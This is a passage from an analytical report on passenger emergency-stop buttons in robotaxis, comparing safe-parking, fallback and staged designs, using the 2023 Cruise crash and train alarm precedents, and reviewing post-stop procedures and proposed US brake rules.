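A fallback button would have stopped the car within a couple of seconds, with little danger at low speed in a car park. "Pull over" would probably have worked too. If the agent's guess about routing was right, the main system could still detect its surroundings and brake, and none of the accounts mentions a collision. But the same routing fault might have kept the car from reaching its new stopping place. Under the time limit suggested in Waymo's patent, the car could then have kept circling for another five minutes.

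If Johns never pressed anything, a different kind of button would not have helped. It would have helped more if the agent had pointed him to "Pull over" on the screen in front of him.

### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

The Cruise robotaxi crash in San Francisco, in which the car dragged a pedestrian, is the best evidence of how pulling over can do harm when a car has misunderstood its surroundings. Nobody was riding in the car, so no passenger pressed a button. The fullest account is in a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, both of which Cruise (2024), then a subsidiary of General Motors, filed with a Californian regulator.

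Cruise commissioned this work, and Exponent relied on Cruise's data. The published analysis also has many redactions. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included General Motors (GM), and that its report omits GM's internal discussions. This affects the report's evidence about the companies' conduct more than the timings from the car's sensors.

At about 9:29 p.m., a woman was crossing a street against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She had already passed through the robotaxi's lane and had paused in the next one when a Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 35 km/h. The impact threw her in front of the robotaxi. Exponent measured what followed from the moment the robotaxi touched her:

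| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, at the last moment when a braking command could still prevent contact |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at about 30 km/h |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | It stops |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
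| 5.8 s | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation triggers another stop |
| 8.8 s | It comes to rest, about 20 feet (6 metres) beyond the first stop |

Cruise's software chose its response to a collision partly by where on the car the impact had occurred. For a frontal impact like this one, it should have made an emergency stop and stayed there. It located the impact using its record of nearby objects from just before contact. By then the pedestrian was so close that the laser scanners detected little of her except a raised leg, and the software wrongly placed her at the side of the car. That led to a milder response, an "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulls over.

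The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but the map mislabeled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the place where the car had stopped and the car drove on to find a better one. Exponent found that no hardware failure or software fault caused this. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to one of the car's cameras throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them.

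Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and wouldn't have driven on without investigating. Koopman (2024) argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car should at least have waited briefly for remote assistance. Staff connected within five seconds of the collision, but the car had already started to pull over about a twentieth of a second after it stopped. He also argues that a car shouldn't move after a collision until it has located every vulnerable person, including anyone underneath it. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles because it could "improperly cause the vehicle to attempt to move" to the roadside after a crash (NHTSA, 2023).

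A plain stop in place would have spared her the 6 metres of dragging, though it wouldn't have prevented the collision or kept the front wheel from running over her. It would also have barely disrupted traffic, since the car was already in the lane it was trying to reach. According to Koopman's timeline, emergency crews arrived about eight minutes after the crash and asked remote staff to keep the car still while they freed her. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes a sudden stop as having made the harm worse in what appears to be the same crash, but Exponent's timeline shows that the added harm came from the movement after the stop.

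If a passenger had been on board and requested "pull over" after the impact, they would have been requesting the same movement that dragged the woman. A fallback that could only brake would have held the car still, but nobody can press a button in a twentieth of a second, so a passenger could at most have cut the dragging short. Preventing the collision would have been even harder. Exponent estimates that drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. A passenger who pressed a button 2 seconds after seeing the Nissan hit the woman would have done so about a tenth of a second before the last useful moment for braking, and it would have helped only if the button immediately commanded maximum braking. After 3 seconds, the robotaxi would already have hit her.

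A simple signal, the difference in wheel rotation, eventually stopped the car, which might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres). The perception system never identified the woman under the car, but the wheel sensors detected that something was badly wrong with how it was moving. The safeguard was slow, triggering four seconds after the car moved off, and the car took another three seconds to stop. Exponent calls the response an "immediate stop", but Koopman notes that this mode slows the car gradually.

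### Giving the main system a short time to prove itself

A staged design allows for the possibility that the main system is failing, but tests it before removing it from control. When the passenger presses the button, the main system keeps control for a short time while an independent monitor measures the car's speed and the distance ahead with its own sensors. The monitor hands control to the fallback unless these measurements show that the main system is stopping the car safely.

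This design applies the Simplex idea to a much narrower task, because after someone presses the stop button, the monitor mainly has to check that the car is slowing down.

Cruise's cars already had graded stops, triggered by faults the car detected rather than by a passenger. According to the taxonomy in Cruise's filing, a car with a serious malfunction could still pull over at the roadside. If it lost some of its main driving functions, a secondary system would slow it gradually and steer it out of places such as junctions. If it lost all of them, it would stop quickly in its lane. With a staged button, the passenger would request the stop and the monitor would check how much the car can still do.

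The monitor could hand over under any of these conditions. The thresholds are illustrative.

| Condition for handing over | Example threshold | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| The main system sends no stopping plan | 0.5 s after the press | Software that has frozen or shut down |
| The car isn't slowing | Less than 5 km/h lost after 1.5 s | Software that accepts the request but drives on |
| Something is too close ahead | Gap within 5 m of the fallback's stopping distance | An obstacle that the main system has missed |
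| The stop takes too long | 20 s after the press | An endless search for a space |
| The car has hit something, or moves again after stopping | Immediately | A repeat of the Cruise pull-over |
| The passenger presses again | Immediately | Dangers that only the passenger can see |

After a handover, the main system shouldn't be able to take back control until someone resets the stop. Otherwise, the two systems could keep passing control back and forth.

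For example, a car is doing 50 km/h and is 40 metres from a stationary lorry when the button is pressed. Its main software has sent a plan but isn't acting on it. The fallback needs 31 metres to stop the car, so the monitor hands over once the gap shrinks to 36 metres, about 0.3 seconds after the press, and the car stops 5 metres short of the lorry. If there is flood water instead of a lorry, a forward radar is unlikely to report it as an obstacle, and the monitor hands over only after the car has failed to slow for 1.5 seconds. By then the car has travelled 21 metres, and the fallback needs another 31, so the car ends up 12 metres into the water. An ordinary fallback button would have stopped it 9 metres short of the water.

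The result may be no better if the main software does respond. The car could slow smoothly towards a kerb space in the water and pass every test, because the monitor can check whether the car is obeying the request but not whether its destination is sensible. The Cruise pull-over would also have passed most of these tests, because it was slow, short and in line with the software's plan. Only the rule about collisions would have caught it, and that rule is easy to write in hindsight. Nobody may have written a rule for the next serious failure. The second press is therefore very important, and the car would have to tell passengers that it is available.

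The collision rule can do harm, for example by holding the car on the tracks after another vehicle hits it at a level crossing. An exception for railway tracks would need a reliable map and a way to check for people under the car, both of which failed in the Cruise crash.

The monitor can also trigger a handover at a bad moment, such as halfway through a lane change, when a simple fallback will leave the car at an angle across two lanes. To avoid this, the main system should only begin lane changes that the fallback could safely finish or abandon. The fallback must therefore be able to sense what is beside the car.

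Strict thresholds cause needless handovers. For example, the rule that the car must slow within 1.5 seconds would reject a sensible plan to hold 100 km/h for a few seconds and then brake into a lay-by. Looser thresholds let a failing system drive for longer. An impatient passenger who presses the button twice will also cause a needless handover if the main system was about to park properly.

Even so, the staged design is better than either simple button in most of the cases here, provided that the monitor and fallback are independent of the main software. It doesn't rely on the assumption that the driving has gone wrong, or leave the passenger dependent on software that has stopped responding. Flood water is the exception, because the car uses up distance that the fallback needs while the main system still has control.

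### The cases compared

The fallback in the table brakes in the car's lane and checks for obstacles ahead. The main system works normally except in cases that involve a fault.

| Emergency | Safe-parking button | Fallback button | Staged design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabin fire in a tunnel | Good if the exit or a lay-by is seconds away, dangerous if the car keeps searching | Quickest way out of the car, but into a traffic lane and perhaps smoke | Good if the time limit is short |
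| Passenger taken ill | Good, especially with a call to remote staff | Poor, because it leaves the patient in traffic | Good |
| Flood water that the car has missed | Poor, because the car may park in it or beyond it | Good if there is room to stop | Poor unless the passenger presses again in time |
| Car crossing a railway | Good, because the car can drive clear first | Dangerous unless the fallback can avoid stopping on the tracks | Good unless a handover happens on the crossing |
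| Hostile people around the car | Poor, because the car may stay beside them | Worse, because it holds the car in place | Poor |
| Circling a car park | Probably good, unless the routing fault also affects parking | Good | Good, with a time limit as backup |
| Person trapped under the car after a collision | Dangerous, because the car may move | Good, because the car stays where it is | Good only with a rule against moving after an impact |

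## What happens once the car has stopped

The Cruise robotaxi stopped, then dragged the pedestrian when it set off again, so what a car does after stopping can matter as much as how it stopped. A safe-parking button usually leaves the car at the kerb with its driving software still in control, while a fallback button usually leaves it in a traffic lane with that software locked out of the controls. The first few tasks are the same in both cases.

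### The first minute at standstill

The car must stay where it is, even if its power fails. If the brakes release on a 5% slope, a car rolls about 20 metres in ten seconds and reaches 14 km/h. Ordinary brakes hold only while something keeps up the hydraulic pressure. In a typical electric parking brake, a motor turns a screw that clamps the brake pads, and the screw keeps them clamped after the power goes off. It is probably safest for the parking brake's own controller to apply it once the wheels stop turning, without waiting for a command from the ADS.

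Tesla's Cybercab does part of this. According to Tesla's emergency response guide, the parking brake comes on if the low-voltage supply, which also powers the lights and door locks, runs low or fails. The brake also comes on if the car rolls faster than 5 mph (8 km/h), though the guide doesn't explain which computer detects this.

Hazard lights warn other drivers, and on Tesla's robotaxis they also signal to rescuers whether the car is driving itself. They flash at the normal rate during pick-ups and drop-offs and about twice as fast when Autonomous Mode is disabled, according to Tesla's April 2026 responder plan for its Model Y robotaxis. The Autopian's *The First Responder's Guide To The Tesla Cybercab Was Released* quotes the same rule for the Cybercab. But the lights also flash rapidly when a car with a connection or hardware problem is still driving itself to find a place to pull over,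 so a rescuer who sees rapid flashing can't be sure that the car has finished moving.

It is harder to decide what the doors should do after a passenger presses the stop button than after a crash. When a Tesla robotaxi detects a collision, it unlocks its doors, and also opens its windows if the airbags have deployed. But if a passenger has pressed the button because of hostile people outside, unlocking the doors would let those people in. A better default is for the doors to open only from the inside, with remote staff able to unlock them for an ambulance crew.

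Passengers who get out may step into traffic. The Cybercab won't open a door automatically if it detects an obstruction, but Tesla's rider guide describes this as a check on the door's path. A vehicle 60 metres back is outside that path, but at 50 km/h it reaches the door in just over four seconds, about as long as someone needs to climb out. Passengers can also override the check by holding an icon on the screen.

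After safe parking, the ADS still monitors the road and can warn passengers about approaching vehicles. After a fallback stop, the main software's perception may well be running too, and if so, its warnings should stay on even though it can no longer steer. But the software may miss a cyclist, and passengers could take silence to mean that the way is clear, so the announcement should always tell them to look for traffic and get out on the side away from it.

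The car should also call remote assistance automatically, since the person who pressed the button may have collapsed. Remote staff need to see and hear what is happening. Under the EU rules that Kröger and Brettin summarise, a car whose safety concept includes a remote operator must give that operator a view of the cabin and the surroundings.

### Moving off after safe parking

A car that has parked itself can usually move again quickly. Motional's *Smart Choices* explains how the company's remote staff help a car that has stopped because its software cannot confidently determine how to proceed. The software has normally worked out several options already, and the employee confirms one or draws a new path on a screen. The car checks the path again before setting off, because a pedestrian may have stepped off the kerb in the meantime. It rejects any suggestion that breaks a traffic rule. Motional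 aims for this to take seconds, though a difficult case may take a minute.

The same procedure could work after a passenger presses the button if the employee first finds out why the passenger wanted to stop. The car could then move forward a few metres to give an ambulance crew room to work, take a new route to a hospital, or continue the original trip. Even a move of a few metres can injure someone who is halfway out of the door, so the car should check that the doors are closed and the passengers are clear before it moves.

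A car may also need to move a short distance because it has parked badly. Tandon and colleagues describe several robotaxis that pulled over during severe weather in Austin, Texas, in places that partly blocked traffic, including a ramp. A car whose ADS is running should be able to correct its position within seconds of getting permission. But the Austin cars had stopped because of the weather, so their software may not have been fit to move them.

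The rules differ on who can permit the car to resume driving. The EU accepts the car's self-checks, but ISO 23793-1, an international standard from 2024, always requires human interaction first, according to Kröger and Brettin. In Germany, the remote operator checks and accepts the manoeuvre the car proposes, or picks one of several proposed manoeuvres. In Switzerland, if the automated driving system can't move the car away, only a driver who is physically there may do so.

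### Releasing a latched fallback stop

A latched fallback stop takes longer to end, because the main software stays locked out until someone decides it is fit to drive. The closest public example is in Tesla's Model Y plan. If a collision or police stop disables Autonomous Mode, the mode stays off until a Tesla representative reviews the incident and deliberately restarts it. After a collision, the car should also stay in place until Tesla's field team or the emergency services finish their work at the scene.

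Opening a door also stops the car, but Tesla advises rescuers to keep the door open, which suggests that the stop may end when the door closes.

Resetting the software is easier than showing that it is fit to drive, because software that has just classified flood water as road may still pass every self-check. Someone has to compare what the sensors recorded before the passenger pressed the button with how the software interpreted it, and ask the passenger what they saw. This might take only a few minutes if the passenger reports chest pain and the recording shows normal driving. But if the passenger reports that the car was heading for a person it hadn't detected, a short review isn't enough to justify letting it drive again.

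If the main software isn't fit to drive, the fallback system might still be able to move the car out of the way. At 5 km/h, moving 30 metres to the kerb takes about 22 seconds. The fallback would need to steer and sense its surroundings, and its engineers would have to verify that it can set off safely as well as stop. A fault in this extra ability could move a car that should have stayed still.

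Otherwise, someone has to fetch the car. If the nearest recovery crew is half an hour away and traffic is at the level assumed earlier, about 300 vehicles would have to get past a car stopped in its lane before the crew arrives.

### The choice between staying and moving

Kröger and Brettin's August 2026 preprint covers what happens after the car has stopped, which most earlier work on minimal risk manoeuvres leaves out. They listed nearly 30 reasons a car might carry out such a manoeuvre and sorted them into three groups: failures within the car's design domain, reaching the limits of that domain, and events the car's designers hadn't considered. The list includes violent interventions and incorrect behaviour by occupants, but not passengers who have a good reason to ask for a stop. The researchers don't claim that the list is complete.

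Two brainstorming sessions, with at most eight knowledgeable participants, produced "scenario trees" for five of the reasons. Each tree starts from one cause, such as a failure of the car's internal power supply. The participants asked a series of yes/no questions and followed both answers to each until every branch reached an end state. The branches have no probabilities, so the trees show what can happen but not how often.

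In most cases, the car could start the manoeuvre safely and stop. In some, it would have kept driving in a way that broke traffic rules or that it wasn't designed for. Many branches ended with the car returning temporarily to traffic to reduce the risk, sometimes with part of its automated driving system (ADS) still defective. In that case, the operator would be responsible for letting a faulty car drive.

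A simple tree for a passenger's press might look like this, for a car that its fallback system has stopped in a motorway lane:

1. Could someone be under the car or touching it? If so, it stays where it is.
2. If not, does the evidence show that the main software was driving correctly? If so, the operator resets it and the car drives to the shoulder.
3. If not, can the fallback system steer the car to the shoulder? If so, it does that slowly.
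4. If not, the car stays in the lane, and the operator alerts the police and sends a recovery crew.

A yes/no decision tree has no "don't know" option, but a real operator will often need one. Kröger and Brettin point out that the operator's main source of information about a stationary car is the car's own automated driving system and sensors, which may be what has failed.

Moving a stopped car can also make matters worse. The connection may drop halfway through the move, a fault may make the car swerve into the next lane, or nearby drivers may not expect a stationary car to set off. Even a car that is fit to drive may be safer staying on the hard shoulder, because it would have to rejoin fast traffic from a standstill.

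The researchers conclude that an operator may have to choose between leaving the car in an unacceptable position and moving it at an unacceptable risk of harm. Suppose, as in the earlier example, the car has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hit for every ten minutes it stands in the lane, and a recovery crew needs half an hour to arrive. The risk of staying is about 3 in 1,000. If damaged steering gives the car a 1 in 500 chance of causing a crash on the way to the shoulder, moving is slightly safer, but if that chance is 1 in 200, staying is safer. If the operator's company accepts no risk above 1 in 10,000, neither option is acceptable, and the operator still has to choose one, probably without knowing any of these numbers.

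Kröger and Brettin suggest keeping cars off roads where a minimal risk manoeuvre would end in an unacceptable position, or letting a car limp on to a better one. Under the first suggestion, a car whose fallback system always stops in lane could not use a long bridge without a shoulder. The second favours safe parking, or a fallback system that can drive some distance.

The study covers only privately owned cars. The researchers note that a fleet has further problems, such as a road shoulder with no room for several stopped vehicles.

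### Incidents in which stopping caused the problem

*When Stopping Fails*, the June 2026 paper by Tandon and colleagues, compiles publicly documented incidents from news reports, San Francisco city and transport agency documents, and a Californian legislative hearing. Its table has 11 entries, dated 2022 to 2026. Some entries cover many events, such as repeated unplanned stops that blocked buses and trams in San Francisco. One involves a food delivery robot that blocked a fire engine. None of the descriptions mentions a passenger pressing a stop button.

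The researchers classify each entry by the part of the driving system that they think fell short. They attribute seven of the 11 entries at least partly to control, six to planning and five to perception. Seven entries fall into two categories each. For example, they attribute a robotaxi stopping near a fatal shooting in Austin to perception and planning, because the car didn't understand the scene and didn't leave room for an ambulance.

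The table can't show how often stopping causes trouble, because its sources mostly record complaints, and a stop that went well is unlikely to appear in a news report or a hearing. The table also includes cars that should have stopped but didn't, such as those that drove through emergency scenes. Tandon and colleagues call the entries a small sample and argue for a central reporting system, since companies and public bodies now report incidents differently.

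One proposal is that cars should take instructions from people nearby. One existing system recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time, in about 0.6 seconds, though only in controlled conditions. Under the same proposal, cars would also use digital maps of roadworks and kerb rules, and follow spoken instructions such as "pull over at the curb". The car would first check that the instruction was feasible, lawful and safe.

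Spoken instructions would be useful to a passenger whose car has stopped in a bad place, because "move forward past the driveway" contains information that a button press doesn't. They would help less after a latched fallback stop, because the software that would interpret them no longer controls the car. Tandon and colleagues propose better remote assistance and remote driving for stranded cars, but note that remote driving needs a fast, reliable connection.

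### Wuhan and San Francisco

When many cars stop at once, remote assistance becomes a bottleneck. In Wuhan in 2026, a system malfunction stopped at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis in the middle of the road, Engadget reports. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped abruptly where they were, and human drivers had to swerve around them, according to Tandon and colleagues. Neither stoppage began with a passenger pressing a button.

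Both cases still show how stopped cars affect a road. Drivers can get past one stationary car, but several close together can block a street. Tandon and colleagues' table includes a smaller case from 2023, when around ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach neighbourhood. They clustered in the traffic lanes of narrow streets and couldn't move out of the way.

A stop button is little help to a passenger whose car has already stopped. The passenger needs a door that opens and someone to talk to. Engadget's account of Wuhan doesn't cover whether the help buttons worked when passengers used them.

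Passengers may struggle to reach a remote operator when many cars stop at once. Tandon and colleagues mention a robotaxi company with 70 remote operators on duty at any time. If 500 cars stop together and each needs three minutes of an operator's attention, the last cars wait 21 minutes for an operator. A passenger with chest pain shouldn't have to wait behind hundreds of cars that only need permission to cross a junction. Companies could give emergency-button calls priority or send them to separate staff.

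A mass stoppage also changes which design works better. If a malfunction has disabled the main software across a fleet, a safe-parking button won't get any of the cars to the kerb. A car with an independent fallback system that can steer may be able to clear the lane on its own. A fallback that only brakes doesn't help once the cars have stopped, and staff may have to release its latch on each car separately.

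### Moving a car that has no steering wheel

After the Austin shooting in 2026, emergency workers steered the robotaxi out of the ambulance's way themselves. Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so emergency workers would need another way to move it. Tesla gave Austin's emergency services guides and training before the car's launch there, according to Axios' *Feds probe Tesla's Cybercabs; Texas takes back seat* (2026).

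First responders dealing with a stranded Cybercab start by calling Tesla. Gizmodo's *First Responders May Have to Push Tesla's Cybercabs*, which quotes Tesla's manual, reports that the company mostly wants to move the car remotely. If that doesn't work, responders can ask for control of the car themselves. They must be in uniform and ready to show a badge or other official identification to a camera on the pillar behind the door. Tesla intends them to use this control only to move the car a very short distance to make traffic safer.

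The control appears to be a joystick on the touchscreen. Two passengers filmed it in September 2026 after their cars arrived with the joystick on the screen, according to Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick* (2026). The layout suggests that sliding a finger up or down drives the car forwards or backwards, and sliding it left or right steers. Separate buttons stop the car and sound the horn. Neither passenger managed to move the car, which suggests that having the joystick on the screen isn't enough to control it.

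The screen also shows the view from the car's cameras and a prompt to close the cabin doors, according to TechSpot's *Tesla Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals*. Tesla tells responders to keep a door open so that the car can't start driving itself, but they may have to close it before they can use the joystick. They would then be relying on Tesla's staff to have disabled autonomous driving properly.

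If the joystick doesn't work, responders can sometimes push the car. It must be in Neutral, because pushing it in another gear can overheat the motor and create a risk of electric shock. They also have to keep below 5 mph, or the parking brake comes on. According to Tesla's towing instructions, they should turn the front tyres by hand if necessary to position the car. If the airbags have deployed and the car can't shift into Neutral, nobody should push it, and a truck must carry it away with all four wheels off the ground.

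Remote control, the joystick and pushing all depend on the car's low-voltage power. If that fails, the touchscreen stops working and the parking brake locks the wheels. This keeps the car from rolling on a hill, but can also leave it blocking an ambulance. Responders can try to restore power through a connector at the front of the car, but they need a 48-volt supply. The 12-volt booster packs that many crews carry for ordinary cars won't work. Tesla advises against restoring power after a collision because it could start an electrical fire.

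These difficulties affect both button designs, but they matter more after a fallback stop, which is more likely to leave the car in a lane without software that can drive it away. In July 2026, NHTSA told robotaxi companies that it had found a clear pattern of driverless cars interfering with emergency services, including by blocking ambulances and firefighters. Stumpf reports in *'Public Trust Is Earned'* that the agency plans to meet the developers by the end of the year to hear how they will fix this.

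## How much authority a passenger should have, and what the rules require

A taxi driver who hears "stop the car" has to work out what the passenger means, and might pull over at the next corner, brake hard, or keep going to the end of a tunnel. The designers of a driverless car make that choice in advance when they decide what the stop button can force the car to do.

### Requests, commands and overrides

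A stop button can give passengers three levels of authority:

- A *request* asks the car to stop, and the car may delay or refuse.
- A *command* obliges the car to stop, but the driving system chooses where and how.
- An *override* stops the car whatever the main driving software decides.

A fallback button, which hands control to a simpler system, overrides the main driving system. Pressing a safe-parking button may be a command or only a request, and passengers can't tell which from the label. In Waymo's patent it is only a request, because the car ignores the press if it is already about to park.

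A deadline is the simplest way to turn a request into a command. If the car must stop within 60 seconds of the press, the driving system can still choose a kerb space, but it can't search indefinitely for a better one. However, a deadline enforced by the main software, like the time limit in Waymo's patent, has no effect if that software freezes, so a command that has to work in every case also needs an override.

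Passengers may also want authority over more than stopping. Koopman's *I have to get out NOW from my autonomous vehicle* includes a passenger who suspects that the police officer stopping the car is an impostor and wants to keep moving until an emergency dispatcher can confirm the stop. Another passenger wants to escape a burning town, but the car's software won't drive through heavy smoke. A third wants to get out at a red light.

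Stopping mostly endangers the traffic behind, whose drivers have some chance to react, while moving off can endanger someone standing directly in front of the car. It is therefore reasonable to give passengers more authority to stop the car than to make it move. In the wildfire case, however, passengers may die if they can't make the car leave the town.

### How train alarms deal with tunnels

Railways have faced the same choice. The old British communication cord let passengers apply the brakes directly, wherever the train was. Modern alarms let the driver intervene. Under the EU's technical specification for passenger trains, the driver has about ten seconds to acknowledge an alarm before the train brakes automatically. A driver who acknowledges it can carry on to a better stopping place. When a train is leaving a platform, someone may be caught in a door, so the alarm applies the brakes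 immediately and the driver can't release them until the train has stopped.

Suppose a 200-metre train is travelling at 120 km/h, and a passenger reports a fire when the front of the train is 2 kilometres from the end of a tunnel. The train can brake at 1 m/s², so it would need 33 seconds and 556 metres to stop.

If the driver doesn't respond, the brakes come on after ten seconds. The train stops 43 seconds after the alarm, with its front still 1.1 kilometres inside the tunnel. If the driver acknowledges the alarm and brakes as late as possible, the whole train can stop in the open 83 seconds after the alarm. The passengers spend an extra 40 seconds on a burning train but don't have to walk more than a kilometre through a tunnel that may be filling with smoke.

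Stopping immediately can be more dangerous than continuing. In 1972, a fire broke out in the dining car of a night express in Japan's Hokuriku Tunnel, which is nearly 14 kilometres long. The crew stopped the train in the tunnel, as the rules required, and 30 people died. Three years earlier, another crew had broken the rules by driving a burning train out of the same tunnel, and nobody died. After the 1972 fire, Japan's national railway changed its rules so that crews would keep going. Although the crew stopped the train in 1972, a passenger alarm that always braked immediately would have had the same effect.

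When a passenger presses the button, a car with a detailed map could apply the same principle by stopping immediately on an ordinary street but waiting until it has left a tunnel. But trains have two advantages. Signals hold back the train behind, so a train that stops suddenly is unlikely to be hit, and the driver can judge whether an alarm is serious.

In a driverless car, the ADS would have to acknowledge the button press instead of a driver. Ten seconds is far too long to wait, because a car at 50 km/h covers 139 metres in that time. In the staged design described earlier, the fallback takes over if the main system sends no plan within half a second. Even a prompt reply from a computer means less than one from a driver, because it shows only that the software is running.

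Driverless metros are a closer comparison because they may have no staff on board. After an alarm, they typically continue to the next station while someone in the control room talks to the passenger. This works because the next station is usually a minute or two away and has platforms, exits and often staff. A driverless car can't always reach a comparable place to stop.

### Children, drunk passengers and pranks

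One reason to limit passengers' authority is that robotaxis can carry people who couldn't legally drive. Serving these people is one of robotaxis' main benefits, and Koopman points out that requiring a qualified driver on board would undermine that benefit.

Koopman writes that an eight-year-old probably shouldn't be able to leave a school vehicle in the middle of a highway to avoid going to school, but a 14-year-old might be mature enough to demand a stop when the car is heading into flood water, or to get a younger sibling out of a cabin filling with smoke. Some American states issue driving licences to 14-year-olds in special cases, and he raises the possibility of a "rider license" for passengers who use such controls.

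The children in these examples differ in their reasons as well as their ages. An eight-year-old who sees smoke should stop the car too, and a 14-year-old can also want to skip school. An age limit would block some of the most important uses of the button, and a driverless bus would have to enforce it on children travelling alone.

The eight-year-old's case also involves getting out, which the car can treat separately from stopping. After stopping for a child, the car could keep its doors closed while remote staff talk to the child. But this is dangerous if the child is right about the smoke, so there has to be a way to open the door without anyone's permission.

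Koopman also asks whether a car should disable its overrides when an adult passenger is drunk, or whether it should be illegal to enter a car with such controls while drunk. A ban would be perverse, since a driverless taxi is one of the best ways for a drunk person to get home. To disable the button, the car would have to detect drunkenness reliably, and it could mistake a stroke for drunkenness because both can cause slurred speech. A drunk passenger is probably more likely to press the button needlessly, but can still notice a real emergency such as a fire.

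Deliberate abuse is harder to dismiss. Someone could stop a car to block traffic, or to get out on a bridge with no pavement. A prankster could order a car, press the button in a busy lane and walk away. A fallback button lets that person block the lane, whereas a safe-parking button usually just makes the car pull over to the kerb at an inconvenient time.

Remote staff could decide which button presses the car should obey. Koopman objects that such staff are expensive, hard to provide for a growing fleet, and possibly too slow in an emergency. His examples are New Year's Eve, when many of the requests may come from drunk passengers, and a natural disaster, when many cars need help at once and the emergency services are already under strain. Staff are more useful after the car has stopped, when they can find out what happened without the car moving closer to a hazard.

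The strongest reason to give passengers authority is that they sometimes have information the car lacks. They can see water across the road, smell burning or notice that another passenger has a knife without understanding the software. If the car has to confirm the danger before it responds, it must rely on its own sensors, which may have failed.

### Deterrents and what they cost

The 2019 paper from the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium separates *misuse*, in which a passenger misunderstands the system, from *abuse*, in which a passenger deliberately defeats its safety measures. It suggests three deterrents: warning labels, a control that takes two motions to activate, and careful placement. It leaves open which of these, or which combination, would work best.

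A label can correct a misunderstanding, such as the belief that the emergency button is the normal way to end a ride, but it won't stop a prankster or a child who can't read. A two-motion control, such as a button under a flip-up cover, prevents a bag or an elbow from stopping the car. Mounting the button on the ceiling puts it out of reach of toddlers, but also of some wheelchair users. The consortium asks developers to consider passengers who may have difficulty activating the control, and recommends that it be "reasonably accessible and always available".

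The paper also mentions possible policies like those for emergency stops on trains, where passengers can be penalized for improper use. A fine may deter pranksters, who have usually booked the ride through an account. But it would not prevent accidental presses, and it could make an anxious passenger hesitate to press the button. Operators should therefore make clear that nobody will be fined for an honest mistake.

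Whether a deterrent is worth having depends on what the button does. A fleet that provides 500,000 rides a week, with one needless press in every 10,000 rides and one genuine emergency press in every 100,000, would have 50 needless presses and five genuine ones a week. If every needless press left the car stopped in its lane for ten minutes, with the 1 in 1,000 chance of being hit assumed earlier, needless presses would lead to a collision about once every 20 weeks.

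Now suppose the operator fits a cover that halves the needless presses but also blocks one genuine press in ten, because the passenger can't open it in time. Over 40 weeks, the cover prevents one collision but blocks 20 genuine emergency stops. The cover is worthwhile only if the collision would do more harm than those 20 missed stops combined. These rates are invented, but operators could measure the real ones.

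A cover to prevent accidental presses is less useful on a safe-parking button, because the car usually ends up at the kerb and accidental presses cause far fewer collisions. A button that always stops the car in its lane needs more protection, even though its users may have the least time to press it.

### Whether passengers should be able to cancel

The consortium left open whether passengers should be able to abort an emergency stop, and suggested basing the answer on the remaining risk to them and other road users.

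Letting passengers cancel a stop makes most sense for safe parking. In the earlier city-street example, the car took 43 seconds to reach the lay-by and stop, which is plenty of time for a passenger to realise they pressed the button by accident. If they cancel, the car only has to resume its route. The fallback stop took only four seconds, which leaves little time to cancel, and drivers behind would already be braking. The main software would also have to take back control of a moving car just after a passenger had apparently signalled that they didn't trust it.

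It also matters who can cancel the stop. If one passenger presses the button because another is threatening them, the attacker could cancel it. The car could require the person who pressed the button to confirm the cancellation, but it may not be able to identify that person. On trains, passengers can't withdraw an alarm once they have raised it, and staff deal with what follows.

A sensible compromise would be to let passengers cancel a safe-parking stop while the car is still moving, unless someone presses the button again, but to let only remote staff release a fallback stop. Passengers then couldn't undo an accidental press of the fallback button themselves, which is another reason to guard it well.

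### The United States: no brake pedal, and no rule for its replacement

Koopman warns that failing to set a consistent policy on passenger authority is also a policy choice. American regulators have so far put off setting such a policy. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed changing the federal brake standard for cars, FMVSS No. 135, which dates from 1995 and assumes a human driver. According to the law firm Sidley's summary, *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the standard requires a foot pedal for the main brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake. Under the proposal, only vehicles with manual driving controls would still need them.

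NHTSA's argument for removing the pedal is partly about passengers' authority. Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), another legal summary, explains that passengers could interfere with the driving system by pressing a pedal within their reach, accidentally or deliberately. This concern is reasonable because the pedal is an override that works only on the brakes. The same concern applies equally to a fallback button that only brakes.

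NHTSA's proposal says the agency expects passengers to have "a means to direct an ADS-operated vehicle to come to a stop" in place of the pedal, and that this would probably vary by manufacturer. When asked about replacing the pedal, a representative repeated this passage to a reporter for Jalopnik's *NHTSA's Plan For Autonomous Car Brakes Will Turn Us All Into Nervous Passengers*. But the proposal doesn't require manufacturers to fit a button or any other control for this purpose.

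In a footnote quoted in The Drive's *Traffic Regulators Vow to Unleash ‘Innovation’ by Eliminating Robotaxi Brake Pedals*, NHTSA says it is "taking no position at this time" on how passengers should be able to direct the car to stop, or on "how the ADS should respond to such direction". It says it will keep considering the issue as it works on ADS performance.

The proposal therefore permits both designs and requires neither. It is worded as if the ADS will be the system that responds, which fits a safe-parking button better, but it doesn't rule out a fallback. It would require on-board systems to apply the brakes, so a car couldn't depend solely on braking signals from outside. A separate fallback computer in the car should satisfy that requirement.

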